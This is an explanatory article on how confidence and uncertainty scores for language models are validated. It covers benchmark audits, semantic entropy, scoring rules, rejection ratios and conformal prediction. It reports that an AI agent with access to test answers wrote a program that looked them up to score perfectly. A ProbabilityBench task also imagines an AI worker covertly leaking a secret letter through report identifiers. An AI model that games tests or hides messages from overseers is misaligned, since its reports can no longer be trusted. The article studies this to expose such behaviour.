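The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one particular implementation. One problem required a program to read type hints, which are notes in code that specify kinds of data. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a correct fix with any other function name failed. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

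The audit also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered a required setting from the software's release notes. High confidence is justified when a model remembers the solution, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the model will be on new code.

FrontierMath also had extensive errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of its 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Some corrections may have changed a problem's wording rather than its answer, so the share of wrong answers in the key may have been lower. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's finding that the changes raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar. A confidence test is more sensitive to such errors than a ranking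 is, because it depends on which individual answers are wrong.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A model that rightly gave such a fix low confidence would look underconfident. Human reviewers named inadequate tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

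Such audits take a lot of work. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, for a total of 1,430 reviews. The choice of what to review can also introduce bias. If researchers check only the answers marked wrong, they will find the mistakes that lower models' scores but miss those that raise them. Auditing a random sample of the answers marked right would help correct for this.

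### Checking long answers claim by claim

Much of what people ask language models to write has no single correct version. Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that requiring external validation would restrict research to toy problems such as multiple-choice tests. They reply that a text's style can vary, but its factual claims are still true or false. For example, a lawyer can word the same argument in many ways, but each case cited in it either exists or doesn't.

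One proposal is to split an answer into its smallest claims and check each one against a suitable source, such as a search engine, a database or, for logical claims, a proof checker. For example, "Mary Shelley, born in London in 1797, published Frankenstein in 1818" contains three claims that a reader can look up separately: her birthplace, her year of birth and the year of publication.

This greatly extends what researchers can check, but it still requires some judgement. Someone has to split the text into claims and decide whether a source supports each one. If a language model does this, researchers are again relying on a model judge, although its task is easier than judging the whole answer from memory. A claim may also be true even if nobody finds a source for it, so the labels need a third category for claims that nobody could verify.

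The confidence score has to apply to the same unit as the label. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with an accurate confidence of 95%. If their errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the errors always occur together, the chance is 95%, and if no two ever occur together, it is 50%. Checking claims one by one can validate the 95%, but a user who needs the whole answer to be right also needs to know how often the errors occur together.

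An answer can be faulty even when every claim in it is true. A treatment plan can leave out a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and a legal argument can cite real cases that don't support its conclusion. Experts can check for such faults, though they may disagree. For questions of taste, such as whether a poem is moving, there may be no fact to check a confidence score against.

*Knowing Your Uncertainty* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem in social science, where researchers use language models for tasks such as classifying texts. It recommends choosing an uncertainty method according to the type of task and the reference data available. It also mentions a stricter position, that researchers shouldn't use a language model for a task where they can't assess its uncertainty. That seems reasonable when the output will serve as scientific evidence, but too strict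 for a first draft that a person will rewrite.

### Do results on checkable tasks carry over?

Chen and colleagues argue that every uncertainty method should pass "unit tests" on tasks such as code and mathematics before anyone applies it to open-ended writing. They say a method that can't tell right answers from wrong ones on tasks where the distinction is clear has no credibility on more ambiguous ones.

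The function-calling results count against this as a strict rule. Ye and colleagues found that the standard version of semantic entropy, which groups answers by whether they imply each other, did substantially worse on function calls than a version that required exact matches. Implication is a sensible test of whether two English sentences mean the same thing, but it works poorly for code. A method can therefore fail on a checkable task for reasons that don't apply to ordinary writing.

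Passing a test on one task is also limited evidence that a method will work on another. Semantic entropy often beats simple answer probability on questions in ordinary language, but it had no advantage on function calls, so a researcher who chose a method using one task could have chosen the wrong one for the other. Generalizing from either task to medical reports is a larger step, because both tasks have short answers and clear labels.

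A score that passes separate tests on several tasks can still fail on a mixture of them. Suppose a score gives right answers 0.9 and wrong answers 0.8 on programming questions, and 0.6 and 0.5 on history questions. The AUROC is 1 on each subject. If the mixture is half programming and half history, and the model answers half of each correctly, the AUROC falls to 0.75 because wrong programming answers score above right history answers. A filter with one threshold would have the same problem. Ye and colleagues tested mixed sets of function calls for this reason, but the results were about as good as on the separate tasks.

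The best evidence comes from checking a sample of the model's answers on the real task. Many tasks that seem uncheckable can be checked with enough time and money. A hospital could randomly select 300 claims that its system had made with 95% confidence and have doctors verify them against patient records and medical references. If errors were independent and only 270 claims (90%) were right, the result would be about four standard deviations below the expected 95%. The hospital would have to repeat the check when the model or the type of patient changed.

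## Can the probability itself be checked, and not only the answer?

If a model gives 300 claims 95% confidence each and the hospital's doctors confirm 270, they learn that its confidence was too high on average, but not whether every claim deserved 90% or half deserved 99% and half 81%. Marking claims right or wrong can test probabilities only in groups, but a researcher who knows the true odds can check each probability separately.

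Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 76.5%, and two models put it at 70% and 90%. The outcome will usually be "yes", and that label favours the model that said 90%, although 70% is closer to the truth. A researcher who knows the odds can compute the expected penalty without waiting for an outcome. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true probability p and a stated probability q, it is

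KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p. Here it is 0.011 for the model that output 70% and 0.076 for the one that output 90%.

### Invented cases with exact odds

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks in which every case has an exact probability. A program draws all the facts of an imaginary case, applies a fixed rule to get the outcome, and writes a memo that reveals only some of the facts. Many combinations of facts can produce the same memo. Among the combinations that fit the memo, the exact probability of a "yes" is the total probability of those that lead to "yes", divided by the total probability of them all.

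One task is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. The worker files reports under 16-letter identifiers. In half of all cases, it writes the secret letter into the identifier, and for an error report it uses the 13th position. The memo doesn't mention this rule. In one published memo, the secret letter lies between a and h, and the 13th letter of the identifier is h. If the worker leaked the letter, the chance of an h there is 1/8. If it didn't, the chance is 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

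(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 76.5%.

The worker either leaked the letter or didn't, but the right probability of a leak depends on what the memo says. It would be 86.7% if the memo had narrowed the secret letter to the range from e to h, and 96.3% if it had named h. So 76.5% is right only for someone who has read this memo and knows the rules of the task. This fits Höltgen's view that a probability always depends on which facts the forecaster takes into account.

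The other two tasks are to predict whether a journal-style submission will be accepted and whether a company will default on its debts. Each outcome depends on eight factors, such as novelty or cash reserves, and on a random adjustment that is not included in any memo. The program uses a fixed phrase for every fact it discloses, so the text includes all of those facts and gives no hints about the hidden ones.

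Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 memos with their outcomes and asked for probabilities on 900 new memos per task. Eight were general language models, and eight were "decision models", which directly return a probability for a yes-or-no question. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence on submissions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. Decision models usually offered better value, accounting for ten of the 14 results that no other model beat on both price and accuracy. Dai and colleagues don't claim that these differences are statistically significant.

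More examples sometimes made the probabilities worse. On submissions, going from no examples to 50 reduced the average divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. A forecaster who always stated the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would be perfectly calibrated but have a divergence of about 0.36, which is still lower than Luna's with 50 examples.

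Knowing the exact odds can also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues let an AI agent write prediction programs with access to the test answers. One program looked up the answers and got every debt case right. But its expected accuracy, the average true probability of the outcomes it predicted, was only 96.1%, below the 97.5% that is the best possible for anyone who sees only the memos. The perfect score therefore came from the stored answers, not from better judgement.

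Researchers can also use the same data to check calibration measures. Dai and colleagues treated the exact probabilities as a model's forecasts and compared them with sampled outcomes, measuring the largest calibration gap across about 50 subgroups. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap was positive at every sample size they tried, because with so many subgroups at least one will show a gap by chance. A researcher who has only labels could easily mistake this for a fault in the forecasts.

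The benchmark's main weakness is that the exact probability assumes knowledge of rules that the models have to guess from a few examples. A model that hasn't worked out where the secret letter goes has good reason to say 50%, and its divergence on the memo above would be 0.15. The measure therefore depends on both how well a model learns the rule and how well it expresses the doubt that remains. Good results on invented memos also don't show how well a model judges its own memory of real facts.

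### Coins, dice and darts

Coins and dice have known odds without any special construction. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", then repeated them with the odds made explicit, for example by asking for a fair coin. They drew five answers to each version. Every answer was a possible outcome, but the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers were far from the real odds:

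| Prompt | Real odds of any one outcome | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, odds explicit | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, odds explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roll a die | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Pick a card | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both answered "heads" every time they flipped a coin and "4" every time they rolled a die. Making the odds explicit helped GPT-4.1 a little with dice and more with cards, but it made DeepSeek worse on both.

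This is good evidence that a token probability is not an estimate of the odds, but much weaker evidence that the models lack information about the odds. A person asked to pretend to flip a coin might always say "heads" and still know the chance is 50%. Toney-Wails and Wails leave open whether the models could reason correctly about the probabilities if asked.

Some of the reference probabilities are also doubtful. The one for "Throw a dart at a map" gives every country the same chance, about 0.4%, although a real dart would hit Russia far more often than Luxembourg. "Pick a Shakespeare play" has no correct probabilities unless the prompt asks for a random choice.

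### Questions with several right answers

Few real questions come with known odds, but researchers can try to measure how the right answers are distributed. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) did this for 3,021 questions with more than one acceptable answer, from the existing datasets MAQA and AmbigQA. They counted how often keywords from each question occurred together with each right answer in English Wikipedia, and used a language model to check that the text stated the fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so the reference distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna.

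They use this reference to separate two kinds of uncertainty. They measure aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that lies in the question, by the entropy of the reference distribution. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. They measure it by the KL divergence between the reference p* and the model's own distribution over meanings, p:

epistemic uncertainty = Σ p* ln(p*/p).

Suppose one model answers "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.63, but its epistemic uncertainty is zero because its answers match the reference distribution. A second model that always answers "Elsa" has a semantic entropy of zero and an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.89. (Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to right answers that a model never gives, to keep the result finite.) Semantic entropy therefore ranks the two models in the wrong order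 of epistemic uncertainty.

If a question has only one right answer, the formula for epistemic uncertainty reduces to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. A model that splits its probability evenly between three answers gives the right one at most 1/3, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.10. For such questions, high semantic entropy always indicates a lack of knowledge. A model with low semantic entropy can still be confidently wrong, but Tomov and colleagues prove that such errors must be rare if the model performs well on average.

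Neither guarantee holds when several answers may be right. If a model splits evenly between two answers, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when the reference is also evenly split, and 0.69 when only one answer is right. The samples look the same in both cases, so no score computed from them can be correct in both. The argument has the same form as the one about Gemma and Walter Matthau, except that the unknown here is how many answers are right.

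Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often each method gave the higher score to the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty, so that 0.5 is chance, as with the AUROC. These are averages over the six models, with the single-answer questions of TriviaQA for comparison:

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
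| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Neural network trained on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Disagreement among models was the best method on TriviaQA and the worst on the other two datasets. Even the network that Tomov and colleagues had trained to predict epistemic uncertainty did poorly. The problem was worse in larger models. When Gemma's size increased from one billion to 27 billion parameters, the figure for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Small models' answers vary when the models lack the relevant knowledge, which is easy to detect, while larger models' answers often vary because several are right.

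The test measures whether the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in Wikipedia. It never marks an answer right or wrong, so these results don't show that semantic entropy stops detecting wrong answers on such questions. A model that always says "Elsa" has high epistemic uncertainty by this measure, but it names a princess from the film every time, which is enough if the aim is only to filter out wrong answers. Matching the spread matters more for a question such as which drug to take for type 2 diabetes, where a user may need to know about the alternatives.

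*MAQA* (2024), the paper that introduced one of the two question sets, comes closer to testing for wrong answers. It reports that AUROC falls when questions have several right answers, and falls much more on its own questions than on AmbigQA. Its explanation is that most AmbigQA questions call for one answer and are ambiguous only in their wording. A clarifying question could resolve that ambiguity, but a question about the essential components of a fire would still have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues' figures also fall further on MAQA, although the two studies aren't directly comparable because the MAQA study asked models to list all the right answers at once.

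### Is a measured distribution the true one?

For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the Wikipedia counts give heat 35%, fuel 36% and oxygen 29%, but oxygen is as correct as fuel. The percentages describe what people write, and they would change if an editor expanded an article. Similarly, how often Wikipedia mentions a diabetes drug is not the probability that a doctor should prescribe it.

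Tomov and colleagues argue that the reference should come from text like the model's training text, because a model with unlimited data would end up reproducing the frequencies in that text. This is a reasonable account of what a perfectly trained model would do, but it means that comparing a model with the reference tests how well the model imitates text. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these particular counts.

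Repeating the test with two other text collections gave similar results, and the methods did even worse when random error in the counts was taken into account. The low scores are therefore unlikely to come from noisy counting. These checks can't show that counting text is the right approach, because all three collections consist of text.

Other researchers use disagreement among people as the reference. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the share of annotators who chose each label for two datasets, and Tomov and colleagues' counts for two others. It defends the counts as independent of any model's predictions. The counts can therefore serve as an outside reference, though they may still be wrong.

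Annotators supply real human judgements, but usually only a few for each item. If 90% of all people would choose one label and 10% another, five annotators will agree unanimously 59% of the time, and the item will look unambiguous. Annotators may also disagree because one was careless or because the instructions were unclear.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses a much less demanding reference, AmbigQA's labels for whether a question has several plausible readings, and tests whether uncertainty scores are higher for the questions that do. People can judge whether a question is ambiguous far more reliably than they can assign probabilities to its readings. But the test can only show that a score responds to ambiguity, so a score that is twice as high as it should be on every question would still pass.

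### Belief against truth

All the references so far concern the world, or at least what people write about it. The Bayesian view, which Chen and colleagues argue against, is that a score should instead match the model's own belief, even if that belief is false.

A simple calculation shows why this isn't a silly demand. Suppose ten sources all make the same claim, each is right 80% of the time, and the claim was as likely as not to begin with. If their errors are independent, the probability that the claim is true is

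0.8¹⁰ / (0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰) = 99.9999%.

If nine of the sources copied the tenth, the probability is only 80%. A reasoner who wrongly assumes the sources are independent should report 99.9999%, because that figure follows from the assumption. Lowering the number would hide the mistaken assumption.

Chen and colleagues also argue that researchers already expect uncertainty to track errors, because they rank methods by AUROC, and a method scores well only if its uncertainty is generally higher for wrong answers than for right ones. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reports a good AUROC and then excuses confident errors as faithful reports of the model's belief. But it doesn't show that measuring belief is a mistake, because AUROC may be the wrong test for it.

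Anyone who wants to measure a model's belief still has to show that a score measures it. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the dispersion of a model's "predictive state" and say that it has no ground truth. In their terms, confidence concerns whether an answer is correct, which can be checked against an answer key. Researchers therefore test uncertainty scores against some other target, usually correctness.

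One example shows how hard it is to say what a model's uncertainty is. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, was given a maths question. Its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so its semantic entropy was low, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The hidden state was the more useful signal here, because the result was wrong according to the answer key. The key can't establish whether the model was "really" uncertain, and asking the model would only add a third signal.

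The traditional Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty, disagreement among many versions of a model, is impractical for large language models. Liang and colleagues point out that the boundary between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty depends on the setting. Two groups that overlap on one feature may separate completely once a second feature is known, in which case the uncertainty that looked irreducible came from a lack of knowledge.

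### Why a single outcome can't reveal epistemic uncertainty

Researchers could avoid the question of what a model believes if they could reward it for reporting its epistemic uncertainty accurately. The Brier score does this for ordinary probabilities. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% can expect the best score by reporting 70%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

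In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved that no scoring rule based on ordinary outcomes does the same for epistemic uncertainty. They consider second-order forecasts, which assign probabilities to probabilities.

A coin shows the core of the problem. Anna is certain that a coin is fair. Ben is certain that it is a trick coin, with two heads or two tails, and considers both equally likely. They have very different beliefs, but both expect heads with a probability of 50% on the next toss. Suppose a rule gives a forecast F the score S(F, heads) or S(F, tails). Anna and Ben both expect F to earn

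½ S(F, heads) + ½ S(F, tails).

The same forecast maximises this for both Anna and Ben, so the rule can't give both of them a reason to report what they believe.

Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish Anna's forecast from Ben's, because Anna expects the tosses to match half the time and Ben expects them to match always. Dai and colleagues tested a method based on this idea with their invented cases, where they could draw any number of outcomes for the same memo. With only a few outcomes per memo, a forecast could fit the observed results well and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities. This gap narrowed as they drew more outcomes.

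A question of fact has the same answer every time it is checked. Looking up Matthau's first film again gives the same title, so repeated labels can't show whether a model that said 50% had good evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Repeated labels suit repeatable events and matters on which people differ, such as how several reviewers would judge the same submission.

### How thermometers solved a similar problem

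Temperature was once similarly unobservable. Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* describes how scientists learned to measure it without a true value to compare against. A thermometer relies on the expansion of a substance such as mercury, but checking that mercury expands evenly requires already knowing the temperature. Different substances also give different readings. If a mercury thermometer and a water thermometer both show 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, the water one will show only about 28 when the mercury one shows 50.

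Scientists first looked for fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was unreliable because its temperature varied slightly between vessels, but the steam above it was steadier. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could do without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines. Experiments on real gases showed how far air thermometers departed from that definition, so scientists could correct them.

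Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. For example, a cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer, but people no longer conclude from this that its temperature is higher in winter.

Uncertainty methods only partly meet these conditions. There are a few fixed points, such as a fair coin, where the right probability of heads is 50%. Token probabilities were far from 50% in the coin prompts, although a model's stated probability might not be. There are no obvious fixed points for how sure a model is about its memory of a film.

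The methods also do poorly on Regnault's test. Changing a single judgement about whether two answers match can change semantic entropy a lot. Different methods also rate mostly different questions as the most uncertain, whereas mercury and air thermometers nearly always agreed on which of two objects was hotter, even when their readings differed. Even if the methods agreed, that would not be enough to validate them, because they can share a fault. For example, several of them can all respond to the length of an answer.

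Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of next-token training predicts when agreement among samples should be calibrated, and tests on step-by-step reasoning support one of its predictions about when calibration fails. But those tests used answers marked right or wrong, so the evidence for the theory concerns correctness, not whether different measures of a model's belief agree.

Heat flows between objects in contact until they reach the same temperature, so thermometers in the same bath respond to the same quantity and should agree. Nothing comparable forces a model's hidden states, sampled answers and stated confidence to converge on one value. In Liang and colleagues' maths example, the hidden states and sampled answers diverged.

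## What would a standard comparable to the Adjusted Rand Index look like for uncertainty?

The Adjusted Rand Index works without anything as exact as the fixed points of a thermometer. It compares a grouping with a reference that people have settled in advance. Random groupings score 0 on average, a perfect match scores 1, and the names of the groups make no difference. Its formula is

(observed − chance) / (best − chance).

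The prediction rejection ratio has the same formula as the Adjusted Rand Index and appears in uncertainty research as early as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019). Chen and colleagues, however, write that uncertainty estimation has no comparable protocol.

### The prediction rejection ratio

The ratio measures how well an uncertainty score works as a filter. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) uses a version in which an infallible reviewer checks answers, starting with the most uncertain, and corrects any that are wrong. An uncertainty score is better if it leads the reviewer to the errors sooner.

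In the ten-answer example, the wrong answers were at ranks 2, 8 and 10, and the AUROC was 0.667. This is how many errors remain as the reviewer works up from rank 10:

| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (average) | 3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Order given by the score | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
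| Perfect order | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points in each row, the areas under them are 15, 11.5 and 4.5. A smaller area is better, so both differences in the formula change sign, which leaves the ratio the same:

(15 − 11.5) / (15 − 4.5) = 0.333.

The score achieves a third of the improvement over chance that a perfect order would bring. The result also equals 2 × AUROC − 1, which is not a coincidence. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derive the area for any accuracy b and AUROC A, as a share of all answers:

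area = (1 − A) b(1 − b) + (1 − b)²/2.

With b = 0.7 and A = 2/3, this gives 0.115, which is 11.5 divided by 100 (ten answers times ten steps). Random scores have A = 1/2 and perfect ones have A = 1. The distance from random to the tested score is therefore (A − 1/2) b(1 − b), and the distance from random to perfect is b(1 − b)/2. Dividing the first distance by the second gives 2A − 1. Lenders have long used this number to test whether credit ratings predict defaults. They call it the Gini coefficient, as *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) explains.

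AUROC already has most of the properties that make the ARI useful, but its chance level is 0.5 instead of 0. Rescaling it to 2 × AUROC − 1 fixes this. The result averages 0 when the scores are shuffled among the answers, just as the ARI averages 0 when items are assigned to groups at random. Transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result, just as renaming the groups doesn't affect the ARI.

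A program can get the top score of 1 on the Adjusted Rand Index by matching the reference grouping exactly, but an honest confidence score often can't reach a ratio of 1. Suppose a model can know only that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half a 50% chance. Scores of 90% and 50% are then the best possible, but they give an AUROC of 0.74 and a ratio of 0.48. A ratio of 1 would require scoring every right answer above every wrong one, which takes more information than the model has.

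### One name for several curves

Researchers don't all use the same curve. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, plot the average quality of the remaining answers rather than the number of errors left. *ReDAct* (2026) does the same but stops once the filter has rejected half of the answers, so that very high rejection rates don't inflate the result.

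The choice matters even for ten answers. Order A below is the one from the example. Order B is the earlier variant with errors at ranks 5, 7 and 8 and the same AUROC. The last two rows average the accuracy of the remaining answers over every number of rejections, up to nine or up to five:

| What the curve shows | Order A (errors at 2, 8, 10) | Order B (errors at 5, 7, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left | 0.33 | 0.33 |
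| Accuracy of remaining answers | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| The same, up to half rejected | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The two orders tie when scored by the count of errors left. Order B scores higher on accuracy over the full range, because the error at rank 2 in order A stays in the average until almost everything else has been removed. When only two answers remain, that error cuts accuracy to 50%. Order A scores higher on the shortened version, which stops with five answers left. Both orders have exactly one error among those five, so whether it is at rank 2 or rank 5 doesn't affect the score.

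Traub and colleagues think confident errors get too much weight. In a test on photographs, the area under an accuracy-based curve gave a better score to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking than its rival. A few confident errors decided the result, and the images involved were ambiguous or mislabelled. Someone worried about confident errors may want this weighting, but it also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the reference labels.

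### What is still missing

The field already has the index but lacks an agreed reference for which answers are correct. Two papers can test the same method on the same trivia questions and still label different answers as correct, because they use different correctness functions.

Clustering has a practical advantage because once people have sorted a set of animal photographs, their labels can be used to test every algorithm on those photographs. Reference answers such as "John Astin" can be reused too, but the AUROC also needs each of a model's answers marked right or wrong, and every new model writes new answers that a person or program has to mark. Chen and colleagues' comparison is therefore partly right, because the marking lacks a standard, although the formula has one. Where a program can mark answers exactly, clustering has almost no advantage.

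### Catching errors with almost no false alarms

Chen and colleagues also propose new measures, including one taken from privacy research. In that field, an attack that reliably identifies a few people in a model's training data counts as a serious breach, even if it is no better than guessing on average. To apply the measure to uncertainty, the researcher flags every answer whose uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. The researcher sets the threshold so that fewer than 0.1% of right answers are flagged, then reports the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

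The measure is meant to expose confident errors that an average over many easy cases would hide. But such a strict limit on false alarms puts the threshold at the uncertain end of the scale, so the measure mostly shows how many errors are obvious. In order A, a threshold with no false alarms catches one of the three errors, the one at rank 10. In order B it catches none, because the two most uncertain answers are right. Order A therefore scores higher, even though it has a wrong answer at rank 2.

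It can still detect something useful. If a model repeats an error in every sample, another method, such as a classifier trained on hidden states, might give that error a high uncertainty and so do well. But a more direct test of confident errors is to count how many right answers a filter can accept, starting with the least uncertain, before it accepts a wrong one. The count is one of seven in order A and four of seven in order B. Chen and colleagues make the related suggestion of computing the AUROC only on the least uncertain answers, but an AUROC doesn't show how many errors there are.

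Checking the 0.1% limit also takes a lot of data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a test would produce an average of one false alarm per 1,000 right answers. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher would need about 3,000 right answers with no false alarms, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Agnimo and colleagues used about 2,000 evaluation questions per dataset, and their models got some of those wrong.

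Scores with few distinct values can also lack a useful threshold. For example, semantic entropy based on counting is at its maximum when a model gives ten samples that all differ in meaning. If more than one in a thousand right answers had that score, the only threshold within the limit would be one that never raised an alarm.

### The area under a stability curve

Chen and colleagues' other measure accounts for a method's sensitivity to settings. A researcher computes the AUROC at many temperatures, for example from 0 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and reports the area under it. A method that works well only near a temperature of 0.7 would get a low value.

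This would discourage researchers from reporting only their best setting. But robustness is an internal property, and the area combines it with accuracy, which can mislead. Suppose one method has an AUROC of 0.70 at every temperature. Another method's AUROC rises linearly from 0.50 at a temperature of 0 to 0.85 at 0.5, then falls linearly back to 0.50 at 1. The areas are 0.70 and 0.675, so the first method scores higher, but anyone who runs the model at a temperature of 0.5 should use the second.

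The area also depends on the temperature range. Methods that compare samples stop working near a temperature of 0, so including that region lowers their area for a reason that may never matter in use. The curve is more informative than the area because users can read off the value at the temperature they use.

### Conformal prediction

Chen and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is to judge scores by how well they work in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, which is its coverage. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, describes the standard procedure for multiple-choice questions:

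1. Take m questions with known answers, and record the confidence that the model gives to the right option in each.
2. Sort these confidences from highest to lowest. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the one at position 0.8 × (m + 1), rounded up.
3. For each new question, put every option whose confidence reaches the threshold into the set.

Suppose the confidences for nine questions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05. The threshold is the eighth highest, 0.30. If the model gives the options of a new question probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two because only they are above the threshold.

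The new question brings the total to ten. If the ten questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. Its right option reaches the threshold in eight of them, so coverage is guaranteed to be at least 80%.

Exchangeability fails if the questions with known answers are about trivia and the new questions are about medicine. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Sets with 90% coverage overall might contain the right answer 98% of the time in anatomy and 82% of the time in surgery.

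### Why coverage doesn't validate a score

Good coverage shows only that the procedure worked as designed, because the counting argument doesn't depend on the quality of the confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the guarantee holds for any score function. Even random scores reach 90% coverage, because the procedure then puts about 90% of the options in each set, or an average of 3.6 out of four.

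The size of the sets is more informative. If two scores have the same coverage on the same model and questions, the one with smaller sets is better at ranking right options above wrong ones. Mariya tested two models with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Jais (an Arabic-extended model), on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. The target was 90%:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage | Options in the average set |
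|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 0.73 | 0.068 | 90.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 0.65 | 0.035 | 90.1% | 78% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 0.60 | 0.042 | 90.2% | 86% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 0.58 | 0.042 | 90.0% | 89% |

Jais's scores on the Arabic questions pass two common tests, with low calibration error and exact coverage, but they are almost useless. Its prediction sets contain 89% of the options, compared with 90% for sets built from random numbers. Calibration error is low because Mariya rescaled the scores, which put nearly all of them close to the model's overall accuracy.

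The ARI's formula also works for set size. On the English questions, random scores give sets that average 3.6 options. The smallest possible average is 0.9, since a perfect score could leave one set in ten empty and still meet the target. Qwen's average of 2.51 options gives (3.6 − 2.51)/(3.6 − 0.9) = 0.40, and Jais's average of 3.44 gives 0.06. These results depend on the models' accuracy as well as the quality of their scores, so they can't show which model has the better uncertainty score.

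Set size is also a weak indicator of calibration. Rescaling cut Qwen's calibration error on the English questions from 0.39 to 0.07, but the average set size stayed at 2.51 options. The threshold comes from labelled data, so it adapts to inflated scores.

### Rare confident errors can escape

Confident errors force the sets to grow only if there are enough of them. Chen and colleagues omit this condition when they argue that the sets grow because the procedure has to include the right answer despite its low score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of at least 90% on 950 of 1,000 questions, and gives a wrong option 99% on the other 50. With a coverage target of 90%, the threshold comes from the 950 easy questions, so it is at least 90% and no set contains more than one option. On each of the other 50 questions, the set contains only the wrong answer.

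Overall coverage still meets the target, which allows 100 misses, because the confident errors account for only half of them. The threshold would drop low enough to include options with a probability of 1% or less only if the target were stricter, such as 99%. The sets would then become very large, as Chen and colleagues predict. Anyone who uses set size to look for confident errors should therefore report it at several targets, including some that allow fewer misses than the number of confident errors they suspect.

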